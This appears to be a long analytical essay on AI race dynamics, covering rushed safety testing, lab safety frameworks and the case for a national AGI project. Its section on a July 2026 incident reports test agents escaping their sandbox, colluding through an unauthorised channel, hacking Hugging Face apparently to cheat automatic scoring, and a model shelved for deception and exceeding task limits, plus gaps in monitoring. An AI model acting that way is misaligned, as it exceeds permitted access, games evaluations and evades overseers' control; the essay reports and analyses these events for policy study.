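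When Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, asked OpenAI about the Financial Times story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework. That document sets out what OpenAI plans to do, so it isn't evidence that testers had enough time for a particular model. Even employees could find this hard to check. One former employee told the newsletter that safety procedures were so compartmentalised that "I could never really tell what we had promised".

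Google and xAI faced a different complaint that year, that they published safety documents late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety document for the model, a short model card, about three weeks later. Google described the March release as experimental and said it had already tested the model. xAI released Grok 4 in July without a safety report and published one about six weeks later. Before the report came out, an adviser to xAI said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities.

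The late documents don't prove that either company shortened its tests, since both may have finished testing on time and been slow to write up the results. But the public was using both models before outsiders could check the results, and by then it was too late for a bad result to delay the launch. Google DeepMind was also one of more than a dozen companies that had made voluntary commitments to the White House on safety testing and transparency.

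### The warnings of 2026

On September 29, 2026, the New York Times described messages it had seen in which two OpenAI employees, months earlier, had raised concerns with executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carried part of the story, executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no further security measures.

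This is stronger evidence than the earlier complaints because the reporters saw the messages. It also records the executives' own reason, whereas the reports from 2024 and 2025 mostly gave the impressions of more junior people.

凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (2026), a longer Chinese summary of the story, includes OpenAI's reply. A spokesperson said that the company took all safety concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. The spokesperson added that OpenAI was improving its safety practices but recognised that it needed to move faster, and that it had slowed some of its AI development.

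The warnings attracted attention because in July, while OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, the models got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents, or copies of the models working on separate tasks, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel they should not have had. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently looking for ways to cheat the test's automatic scoring.

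OpenAI's technical report includes a timeline:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and found that agents had reached the internet when they shouldn't have.
- **June 27:** A monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to a hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- **July 5:** After an outage, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of an internal system. It closed the gaps it had found and restarted the hacking tests two days later.
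- **July 8:** Agents reached the internet again.
- **July 11 to 13:** Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- **July 19 to 21:** OpenAI noticed unusual activity, connected it to the break-in, informed Hugging Face and made the incident public.

Agents had internet access for eleven days before OpenAI noticed. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of the early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

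OpenAI already had programs that read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of misbehaviour. It ran them on much of its training and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of these programs would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This supports the main complaint of the two employees, who had warned about poor monitoring during tests.

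### Did a release date cause the incident?

The link between the emails and the break-in is weaker than the order of events suggests. OpenAI (2026) stated on July 28 that none of the models involved was planned for an upcoming release. The main one was a research prototype that the company never meant to release, and nearly all the other agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

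OpenAI offers a different explanation for the missing monitors. It says it had concentrated on its staff's use of AI for coding and paid less attention to research. Poor communication partly explains the missed signals, since the leaders handling the July 5 outage didn't know about the message board that another team had seen in May, or didn't understand its importance. Both failures could happen at a company with no deadline.

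Haste could still have contributed indirectly. If executives would not slow down to improve product monitoring, staff may have had no chance to build better monitoring for research models either. The hacking tests may have restarted after two days because of pressure, or because of misplaced confidence in the repairs. To find out, an investigator would need the dates of the emails, the models they concerned and the reasons staff gave on June 27 for letting the run continue.

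METR's investigation can't settle this. OpenAI and METR agreed in advance that it would not cover how well the safeguards worked or how OpenAI planned to fix them, and it mostly covered one week in July. METR could therefore describe in great detail what the agents did without examining why nobody stopped them.

### The case for OpenAI

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Its head of safety systems said the model was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed the limits of a task (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

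In this case a test result did stop a launch, at an obvious commercial cost. Jackson gives OpenAI "a fair bit of credit" for the decision but objects that a private company shouldn't be making it alone. The timing makes the decision weaker evidence about earlier years. OpenAI shelved the model two months after a public disaster, when Alabama's attorney general had already subpoenaed the company. A company may be much more careful under such scrutiny than it was before.

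By late August OpenAI had also paused some training of models it planned to release and put its largest planned training run on hold, which it said came at "significant cost". Responders must now pause the activity behind the most serious alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Under that rule, staff could have had to justify continuing the run on June 27. The newsletter Platformer points out that no law required OpenAI to publish so much about the incident.

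In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during tests (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*). The Chinese summary adds Google to the list but reports that OpenAI had the most known cases of worrying behaviour. Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, blamed OpenAI's poor security and careless training but thought the other companies were not much better.

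Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models and had no launch date to meet, told OpenAI on August 3 that models from OpenAI and another laboratory had gone beyond the scope of a routine hacking test. This suggests that such tests had become difficult to contain even without commercial pressure, although pressure could still make a developer slower to notice or respond. An incident in September also suggests this, because OpenAI's latest model reached the internet even after the company had paused work and added safeguards.

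### Can AI make testing faster?

Automation is the best innocent explanation for shorter tests. OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to check the security of its test environments continuously, which could find weaknesses that an occasional human check would miss. AI can also save a lot of time in analysis. In METR's investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI working with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). METR thought a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in that time without AI agents.

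But the agents made mistakes that took the researchers some time to notice. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The agents also wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, often without highlighting the most important findings, so the researchers had to rely on much of it without checking.

METR used GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, and copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign that the model lied about what the transcripts contained, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed a lie. A developer has the same problem when it uses its own model to help test that model or a closely related one. The developer can run many more tests in a week, but it still needs people to decide whether to trust the results.

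### Commercial pressure or belief in AGI?

A rushed test is an example of the company argument for racing only if people rushed it because they thought AGI was close. Companies in many industries cut corners to launch products on time, usually for reasons unrelated to AGI.

The people closest to these cases gave ordinary commercial reasons. Saunders mentioned a shipping date, Leike mentioned products, and the executives wrote in emails about releasing models on time. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, reports that some staff who had raised security concerns concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because the competition is so tense. The story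 adds that extra security could complicate OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public. The critic Gary Marcus called OpenAI a "greedy company" in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026).

None of this rules out a belief in imminent AGI as a motive. Employees don't always know why executives are in a hurry, and at OpenAI that belief is hard to separate from commercial motives. Its leaders argued as early as 2017 that AGI might be near and that reaching it would take enormous sums. An executive who still thinks so could see every successful launch as a way to pay for AGI, and would describe the deadline in the same words as one who only wanted sales.

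Showing that the executives had short timelines would not be enough either. In 2024 Kokotajlo gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2027, but he considered OpenAI's reviews too weak and thought a near date made careful testing more urgent.

Suppose that a company driven by sales and a company driven by a belief in imminent AGI would each rush a given test 60% of the time. A rushed test would then not be evidence of either motive. But suppose investigators would find a memo giving the approach of AGI as the reason in 20% of the belief-driven cases and 2% of the sales-driven ones. Finding such a memo would multiply the odds of the AGI explanation by ten.

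Several other kinds of evidence could help to separate the two:

| Evidence | If launch pressure is the cause | If belief in imminent AGI is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons written down at the time | A launch event, a rival's product, revenue | A forecast of AGI, or the need to reach it first |
| Which models get short tests | Products with a launch date | Also internal models that speed up research |
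| What happens when executives expect AGI later | Little change if competition stays the same | Longer tests |
| What the company sacrifices | Research time, to ship products | Product sales, to free computers for research |
| Companies whose leaders doubt that AGI is near | They rush tests just as often | They rush tests less often |

The public evidence is thin and mixed. The emails are consistent with pressure to launch. The weak monitoring of a prototype with no launch date fits the AGI explanation slightly better, because a company racing towards AGI would hurry to learn from its research models, but simple neglect would explain it at least as well. OpenAI gave up both sales and research time when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and paused training, so by the autumn of 2026 neither motive was strong enough to override everything else.

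Which rules would help depends on why developers are hurrying. A law that set a minimum testing period before release, or let an outside body decide when a model was ready, would reduce launch-date pressure. But it would not have covered the prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never planned to release it. If developers are hurrying mainly to reach AGI, the riskiest models may be those they use only internally, and a rule would have to apply before a company starts using or testing them.

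## Do safety commitments survive when a rival pulls ahead?

A bad test result changes little unless the company has promised to act on it. The leading developers have made such promises in writing, but OpenAI and Anthropic have reserved the right to do less than they promised if a rival is careless. Anthropic had also promised to pause regardless of what its rivals did, but it dropped that promise in February 2026, before any rival had forced it to choose between keeping the promise and falling behind.

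### How a safety framework works

A company's safety framework combines a capability threshold, the safeguards a model needs once it reaches that threshold, and a promise not to go ahead without them. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), one threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of mass destruction. A model with that ability needed protection against misuse and against theft by groups such as criminals and terrorists. Anthropic would treat a model as having passed the threshold unless it could show otherwise.

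If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If it couldn't do that, it promised to replace the model with a weaker one or, if the problem was security, to delete the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also promised to stop training equally capable models: "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's name for a set of safeguards.

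OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out what those safeguards would be.

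Safeguards can slow a company down relative to its rivals. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A rival with the same computers but no such monitoring could do about a fifth more work. A company that stops development altogether may give the lead to a less careful one, which is the main difficulty with making a safety promise alone.

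### The promise to step aside

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be the project having "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI made this promise because it was worried that late-stage AGI development could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions".

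Here a short timeline is a reason to stop racing. The closer the rival is to AGI, the stronger OpenAI's duty to help it.

OpenAI has never announced that it was applying the clause, and nobody else can make it do so. OpenAI decides whether a rival is safety-conscious, whether its values are acceptable and how close it is to AGI. Legg's 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 doesn't show that the two-year test is met, because the Charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is much more demanding. Legg's forecast also isn't specifically about Google DeepMind. OpenAI's founders wanted someone other than Google to build AGI first, so they might not have accepted DeepMind as the project to help.

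OpenAI later cited the clause and the cap on investors' returns as among the ways its structure gave it the right incentives. But Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI left the promise out of a new set of principles in April 2026. The Charter was still online in June, so it is unclear whether OpenAI considers the promise binding.

Altman had written earlier that month that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that the only solution was to share the technology so that nobody had the ring. On that view, helping one careful project finish first would be a mistake, because even a careful winner would have too much power.

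### When OpenAI may lower its safeguards

The 2025 framework covers the opposite case, in which the rival is careless. If another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability and doesn't protect it comparably, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements for that kind of danger. It must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done, and then meet three conditions:

- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
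- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change.
- OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to support that claim.

The three conditions do limit OpenAI, though OpenAI judges whether it has met them. Rivals' behaviour can also influence its routine safety assessments, to which the framework doesn't attach those conditions. Whenever OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. OpenAI's leaders can reject the group's advice.

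Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the competitor clause when OpenAI published it. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) raised a broader objection in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They examined which actions the framework requires, encourages or allows, and concluded that it doesn't guarantee any practice for reducing risk.

The framework's hardest test came in the summer of 2026. In August, OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its upcoming Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach that threshold. Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

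By then OpenAI had paused some training, and it does not appear to have used the competitor clause to avoid doing so. But it was also rewriting the framework while Astra was approaching the threshold. This was partly planned, since OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. Still, the company was setting the standard when it already had a valuable model that would have to meet it.

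### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic originally described its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The commitment was always partly conditional. In a footnote to the 2025 version, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and seriously endangered the world. If Anthropic did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own, and press the US government to regulate.

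That exception was in some ways looser than OpenAI's. Anthropic could act before the rival had passed the threshold, and it didn't have to remain more protective than the rival.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, made a much larger change. It separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. The change mainly affects the more dangerous models it expects to build later.

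The new policy requires Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has a significant lead and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has that lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong safety case, it must match those competitors' protection before going ahead.

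| Text | When it applies | What the company must or may do | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter (2018) | A careful rival is close to AGI | Must stop competing and help | OpenAI judges whether the rival qualifies |
| OpenAI's framework (2025) | A rival has a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | May adjust its own safeguards | Must admit it, stay more protective than the rival and not meaningfully raise overall risk |
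| Anthropic's policy (2025) | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | May lower its own safeguards | Must acknowledge the danger and argue for regulation |
| Anthropic's policy (February 2026) | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all relevant rivals are careful | Must delay if its own safeguards fall short | No duty to delay in other situations |

The two situations that require a delay do not include the most likely one, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. If each of five rivals had an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all five did would be only 33%.

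The old policy required Anthropic to assume a model was dangerous if it couldn't tell. Under the new policy, neither duty to delay clearly applies if Anthropic can't tell how advanced or careful its rivals are. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack this information, and this could be the normal situation because companies keep their best models secret.

Anthropic has since softened the change a little. By July, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* included a statement of intent that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too. Anthropic described the original April revision on this point as mostly a clarification.

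The July version also narrowed the threshold for AI that automates research. The threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools only kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed dramatically. That autumn, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before. This seems close to the threshold, but the estimate uses a different baseline period.

### Anthropic's reasons

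Anthropic gave three reasons for restructuring the policy: its tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might find it impossible to build some of the safeguards needed for more capable models. For the third, it cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

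Anthropic had hoped that governments would be helping companies coordinate by the time its models became that dangerous, but AI advanced faster than the politics did. In that sense, short timelines contributed to the change, although the policy contains no forecast of when AGI will arrive.

The difficulty of building safeguards doesn't justify proceeding without them, because a promise to stop until a model is safe matters most when making it safe is hard. Anthropic's case for proceeding therefore depends on what its rivals would do during a pause. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive quoted by Semafor said more bluntly that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

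Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Changing the policy early has an advantage, since a company that waited until a pause was due would seem to be inventing an excuse. But it also means Anthropic gave up the promise before finding out whether keeping it would have influenced anyone.

Anthropic could have kept its promise in name by defining the next safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but it rejected that option as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Under the new version, if Anthropic wants to proceed partly because rivals are creating similar risks anyway, it must publish an analysis of those rivals and explain the benefits of going ahead. When that argument plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

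### When a rival's carelessness matters

Defenders of these clauses say a promise achieves nothing if it only removes the careful company from the race. Whether they are right depends on the danger.

For misuse, the argument can be strong. Suppose an unprotected model would create a 10% risk of a catastrophic attack, and good safeguards would reduce that to 2%. If a rival has already released an equally capable model without safeguards, attackers can use that one instead, and the risk stays at 10% however well the careful company protects its own model.

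Loss of control works differently, because each system can fail by itself. Suppose a rival's system has a 10% risk of escaping control and a second company builds one with the same, independent risk. The chance that at least one escapes is 19%. If the second company first cuts its own system's risk to 2%, that chance falls to 11.8%. Its safeguards reduce the overall risk by 7.2 percentage points, almost as much as the eight points they would if the rival didn't exist.

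A careless rival is therefore a poor reason to relax precautions against loss of control. OpenAI may relax its precautions only if doing so does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and this condition should rule out most such cases if the company applies it strictly. Anthropic's 2026 policy has no equivalent condition, though the company must publicly assess its models' risk both in absolute terms and relative to its rivals.

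These figures don't include two possible effects of stopping: the careful company may lose research and influence, and its absence may ease the pressure on everyone else. In Gan's model, one company's extreme restraint made catastrophe considerably less likely even though its rivals kept racing. The companies in that model were all equally careful, so the benefit might be smaller if the safest one dropped out, but a lone pause would become pointless only if the benefit were much smaller.

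A safety commitment can also do good before a company has to meet it, as Anthropic's work against jailbreaks showed. Anthropic hopes to preserve this effect by publishing safety goals and grades for its progress, but it calls the goals "not hard commitments". If meeting a goal would delay a launch, a company has to weigh the embarrassment of missing the goal against the money it would lose by launching late.

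### Can every company blame another?

Critics also fear that the least careful developer will set the standard for everyone. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a "vicious cycle" in which looser commitments speed up AI development, which gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments further. Anthropic shares the fear about the least careful developer but disagrees with the critics about whether it should bind itself to safety commitments.

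OpenAI's wording would prevent the simplest version of this cycle, in which two companies take turns lowering their safeguards, because they can't both be more protective than each other. But if a single company were careless, the rest could still lower their safeguards to just above its level. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, so there are several candidates, although a company with weak safeguards matters under OpenAI's clause only if its model is dangerous enough.

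Companies will also disagree about who is careless. Mistral told Axios that the index penalised open models like its own, whose weights anyone can download, and argued that businesses using them can build in whatever safety controls they need. OpenAI might think such a model lacks comparable safeguards, while Mistral would say that its customers had supplied them.

There is some evidence that companies have moved towards the more permissive position. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta once banned military uses of their models but gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. They joined xAI and Mistral in seeking defence work. Competition may have contributed, but so may government demand and changing views about national security.

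The claim that nobody can slow down alone may also reinforce itself. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that one company can't slow development without regulation. Each may be sincere, but his statement also gives the other company reason to think its rival probably won't stop.

### The backlash against Anthropic

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objected that the February change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. This objection is separate from whether the new policy is better. If a company can withdraw a promise once it becomes inconvenient, employees, customers, governments and rivals have less reason to trust its next one.

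Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thought the old policy had been inadequate from the start. She thought Anthropic had focused on possible future catastrophes while neglecting harm from existing chatbots, and was now dropping a "veneer of safety". Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September. According to Fortune (2026), he thought both companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety.

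On November 18, the Center for AI Safety organised the public statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The main charge was that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark.

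That range makes the statement harder to interpret. Someone who wants faster progress is unlikely to want Anthropic to restore its pause commitment, and may have signed because the company's actions seemed inconsistent with its warnings. The statement is better evidence that the signers distrust Anthropic than that they agree on what it should promise.

Amodei defended Anthropic's record on November 30, in the essay that announced a delay to the company's next model. The delay is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes hold back without a rule requiring it to. But outsiders couldn't have counted on the delay in advance, and the old commitment was meant to give them that assurance.

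### Promising together

If one company can't safely stop alone, several could agree to stop at the same threshold. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, includes such a pause among the ways developers could cooperate, along with testing each other's models and sharing accident reports. A joint pause would give them time to investigate a danger without losing ground to one another, though it wouldn't bind a developer that refused to join.

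American competition law may discourage such agreements. Rivals that agree to hold back a product could appear to be restricting output, which draws antitrust scrutiny because it can raise prices. Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can deter companies, and proposes clearer guidance and legal protection for genuine safety work. Anthropic asked regulators for such guidance in 2024.

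In its 2026 policy, Anthropic prefers a stronger solution, in which outside bodies decide which developers must make a safety case and whether each case is good enough. A careful company would then no longer have to break its safety commitments to keep up with its rivals, provided that the rules also covered the ones it fears most.

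## Should a democratic state run a national project to build AGI first?

Rules that bind every company at home would ease the pressure on careful developers, but they wouldn't bind a rival country. Supporters of a national project therefore think a democratic government should take charge of the work itself and build AGI before other countries do. Their best arguments concern security and political control, and a government could act on those without racing. The case for winning is weaker, because the more decisive an advantage superintelligence would give, the more reason other states would have to stop whoever was about to build it.

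### From a short timeline to a government project

In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that AI would be rapidly improving itself by 2028 or 2029 and that superintelligence would follow by 2030. One of the essays, *The Free World Must Prevail*, argues that even a short lead would then decide the balance of power.

Aschenbrenner's main example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had military technology 20 to 30 years ahead and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. At ten years of progress per year, a two-year lead would amount to about 20 years of technology, roughly the gap in the Gulf War. A two-month lead would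 amount to less than two years, although he thinks even months could be decisive if AI improves itself very quickly.

Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the example doesn't show that better technology would defeat a nuclear power. Aschenbrenner answers that superintelligence could locate submarines, sabotage missile launchers with tiny drones and build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. Fearon disputes this, and nobody can test it yet.

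In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will take control of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. He thinks it could do so without nationalising the laboratories, either by treating them as it treats Boeing or Lockheed Martin or by forming a joint venture in which the leading companies "voluntarily" merge. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. He presents this mainly as a forecast, though he also calls it the only sane option. He has a financial interest in the subject because he founded an investment firm focused on AGI, according to his profile at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024).

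### What the United States has done since

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This recommendation comes first in the *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations*, but the list follows the order of the report's chapters, so first place doesn't by itself make it the Commission's top priority. Still, the commissioners approved the whole report unanimously, as Cleveland (2024) noted in *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*.

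The Commission's version of AGI would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to what most people call superintelligence. Under its plan, Congress would fund multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give their supplies a "DX Rating", the highest priority for filling orders.

Those steps would speed up several competing companies, but would not merge them, protect their secrets or reserve time for safety. Unlike Aschenbrenner's plan, the recommendation has no safety condition.

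A year later, in an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), President Trump also called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". But the order doesn't mention AGI and is mostly about using AI in science. It requires the Department of Energy to combine government data, supercomputers and automated laboratories in one platform and to train AI models for particular sciences. The department had 270 days to try to show that the platform worked for at least one national challenge, in a field such as biotechnology, nuclear energy or semiconductors. The work depends on Congress making money available.

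By its first anniversary, the Genesis Mission had 297 research projects at 369 institutions and $2.5 billion in tools and computing from its partners, according to the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026). One project aims to simulate up to a billion electricity-grid scenarios in 24 hours, and another will apply AI to designing, licensing and running nuclear plants. *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) puts the mission's total size at $5 billion, or 0.5% of $1 trillion. Even that may be straining other budgets. The official in charge has pushed back on reports that his office was diverting research money to the mission, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

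The Department of Energy now writes "Super Intelligence (SI)" where Trump's order used "artificial intelligence", and in October it announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence" for science (Department of Energy, 2026). The name could easily mislead, because simulating an electricity grid doesn't require a system that outperforms humans in nearly every domain.

| | Goal | What happens to the leading AI companies | Provision for safety |
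|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's project | Superintelligence before authoritarian states | They merge under government direction | Spend part of the lead on alignment |
| The Commission's programme | AGI first | They receive contracts and priority for supplies | None in the recommendation |
| The Genesis Mission | Double American scientific productivity within a decade | They stay independent | Cybersecurity and vetting of users, but nothing on loss of control |

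The Genesis Mission is therefore not a national project to build AGI, although faster AI development is among its aims. Aschenbrenner's forecast could still come true, since his dates run to 2028. He expected a frightening demonstration, such as AI hacking critical systems, to change minds in Washington. The Hugging Face break-in was at least a mild version of that, but the White House accord that followed left the companies competing with each other.

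### The best case for a project

Security is the strongest reason to involve the government. If a rival can copy the finished model, a country gains no lead from building it first, and the rival needn't follow its safety precautions. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory. Outsiders can't easily check this, but RAND also doubts that companies can keep out the best state hackers on their own. Under Aschenbrenner's plan, the government would vet and monitor researchers, restrict their freedom to leave and guard the data centres.

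A merger would also end the race among American companies. The merged project's managers could postpone a training run by three months without losing the lead to a domestic competitor.

Aschenbrenner also thinks the head of a company with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. Democracies don't let private companies own finished nuclear weapons, and he sees no reason to treat a more powerful technology differently. He trusts elections, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders more than AI companies' own governance, which he thinks failed the first time it was tested. Congress and even the vice-president didn't know about the original Manhattan Project, but he wants Congress involved this time and suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials.

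The last part of Aschenbrenner's case is that a large enough lead would give the United States time for safety work. He thinks a lead of about two years would be enough, while two months would leave no time. Once the United States was clearly going to win, he would have it offer China a deal. Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on building its own superintelligence.

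Aschenbrenner isn't confident that the government would run the project well. The early history of the atomic bomb supports his doubts. After Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a grant of $6,000, and the full-scale effort didn't start until December 1941. Aschenbrenner concludes that if the government is going to step in anyway, it should start a couple of years early. Officials who took over in the middle of an intelligence explosion would have to learn the subject, merge the companies and secure the models all at once.

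### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the main assumptions behind this plan but argue that those assumptions count against it. They suppose that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. On these assumptions, a project would have to avoid war, then loss of control, then a concentration of power at home.

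War is the earliest risk, because rivals would have to act before the project succeeded. If China knew that an American system would soon cancel its nuclear deterrent, it would regard the project as a threat to its existence. A limited attack on data centres and chip factories, by hacking or with conventional weapons, might seem less dangerous than waiting. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about such a race, in which the players who were behind regularly started a direct military conflict.

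They see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger:

- **China doesn't understand what superintelligence would mean.** But then China isn't racing to build it, and the main reason for the American project disappears.
- **China doesn't know how far the project has got.** This is unlikely, because a project on that scale would need enormous data centres, a great deal of electricity and many specialists.
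- **China expects to win.** But then the race is close, and the United States has no time to spare for safety.

Better security would not solve the problem either. It would make it harder for China to keep up by stealing the project's work, but that would make sabotage or an attack more attractive.

This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner, because the two-year lead that is supposed to make his project safe would also give China the strongest reason to attack it. He warns that the incentives for first strikes will be "tremendous". His answer is the deal, which he hopes China would prefer to a last-ditch attempt at sabotage. But he rejects the idea of an earlier treaty because either side could break it and race ahead. China would have the same reason to distrust an American promise, and by then it would have far less power to enforce one.

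If the project survived, its managers would still have to control what they had built. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate the chance of failure, but they argue that a decisive advantage makes it worse and more likely. A system that could defeat a great power's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that made it. The system would probably have to improve extremely fast, perhaps through recursive self-improvement, to gain such an advantage over rivals who also have advanced AI. Safety methods that worked a month earlier might stop working, and researchers would have little time to replace them.

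It is hard to deny that losing control of an AGI would be catastrophic. The likelihood of that happening depends partly on how fast the project's managers went, and they could slow down if they had a safe lead. But they would not have a safe lead if rivals were preparing to steal or destroy the project's work.

Finally, if the managers kept control of the system, whoever gave it orders would have the same advantage over other Americans as over foreign armies. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup far more likely and leave democracy dependent on the goodwill of a few people.

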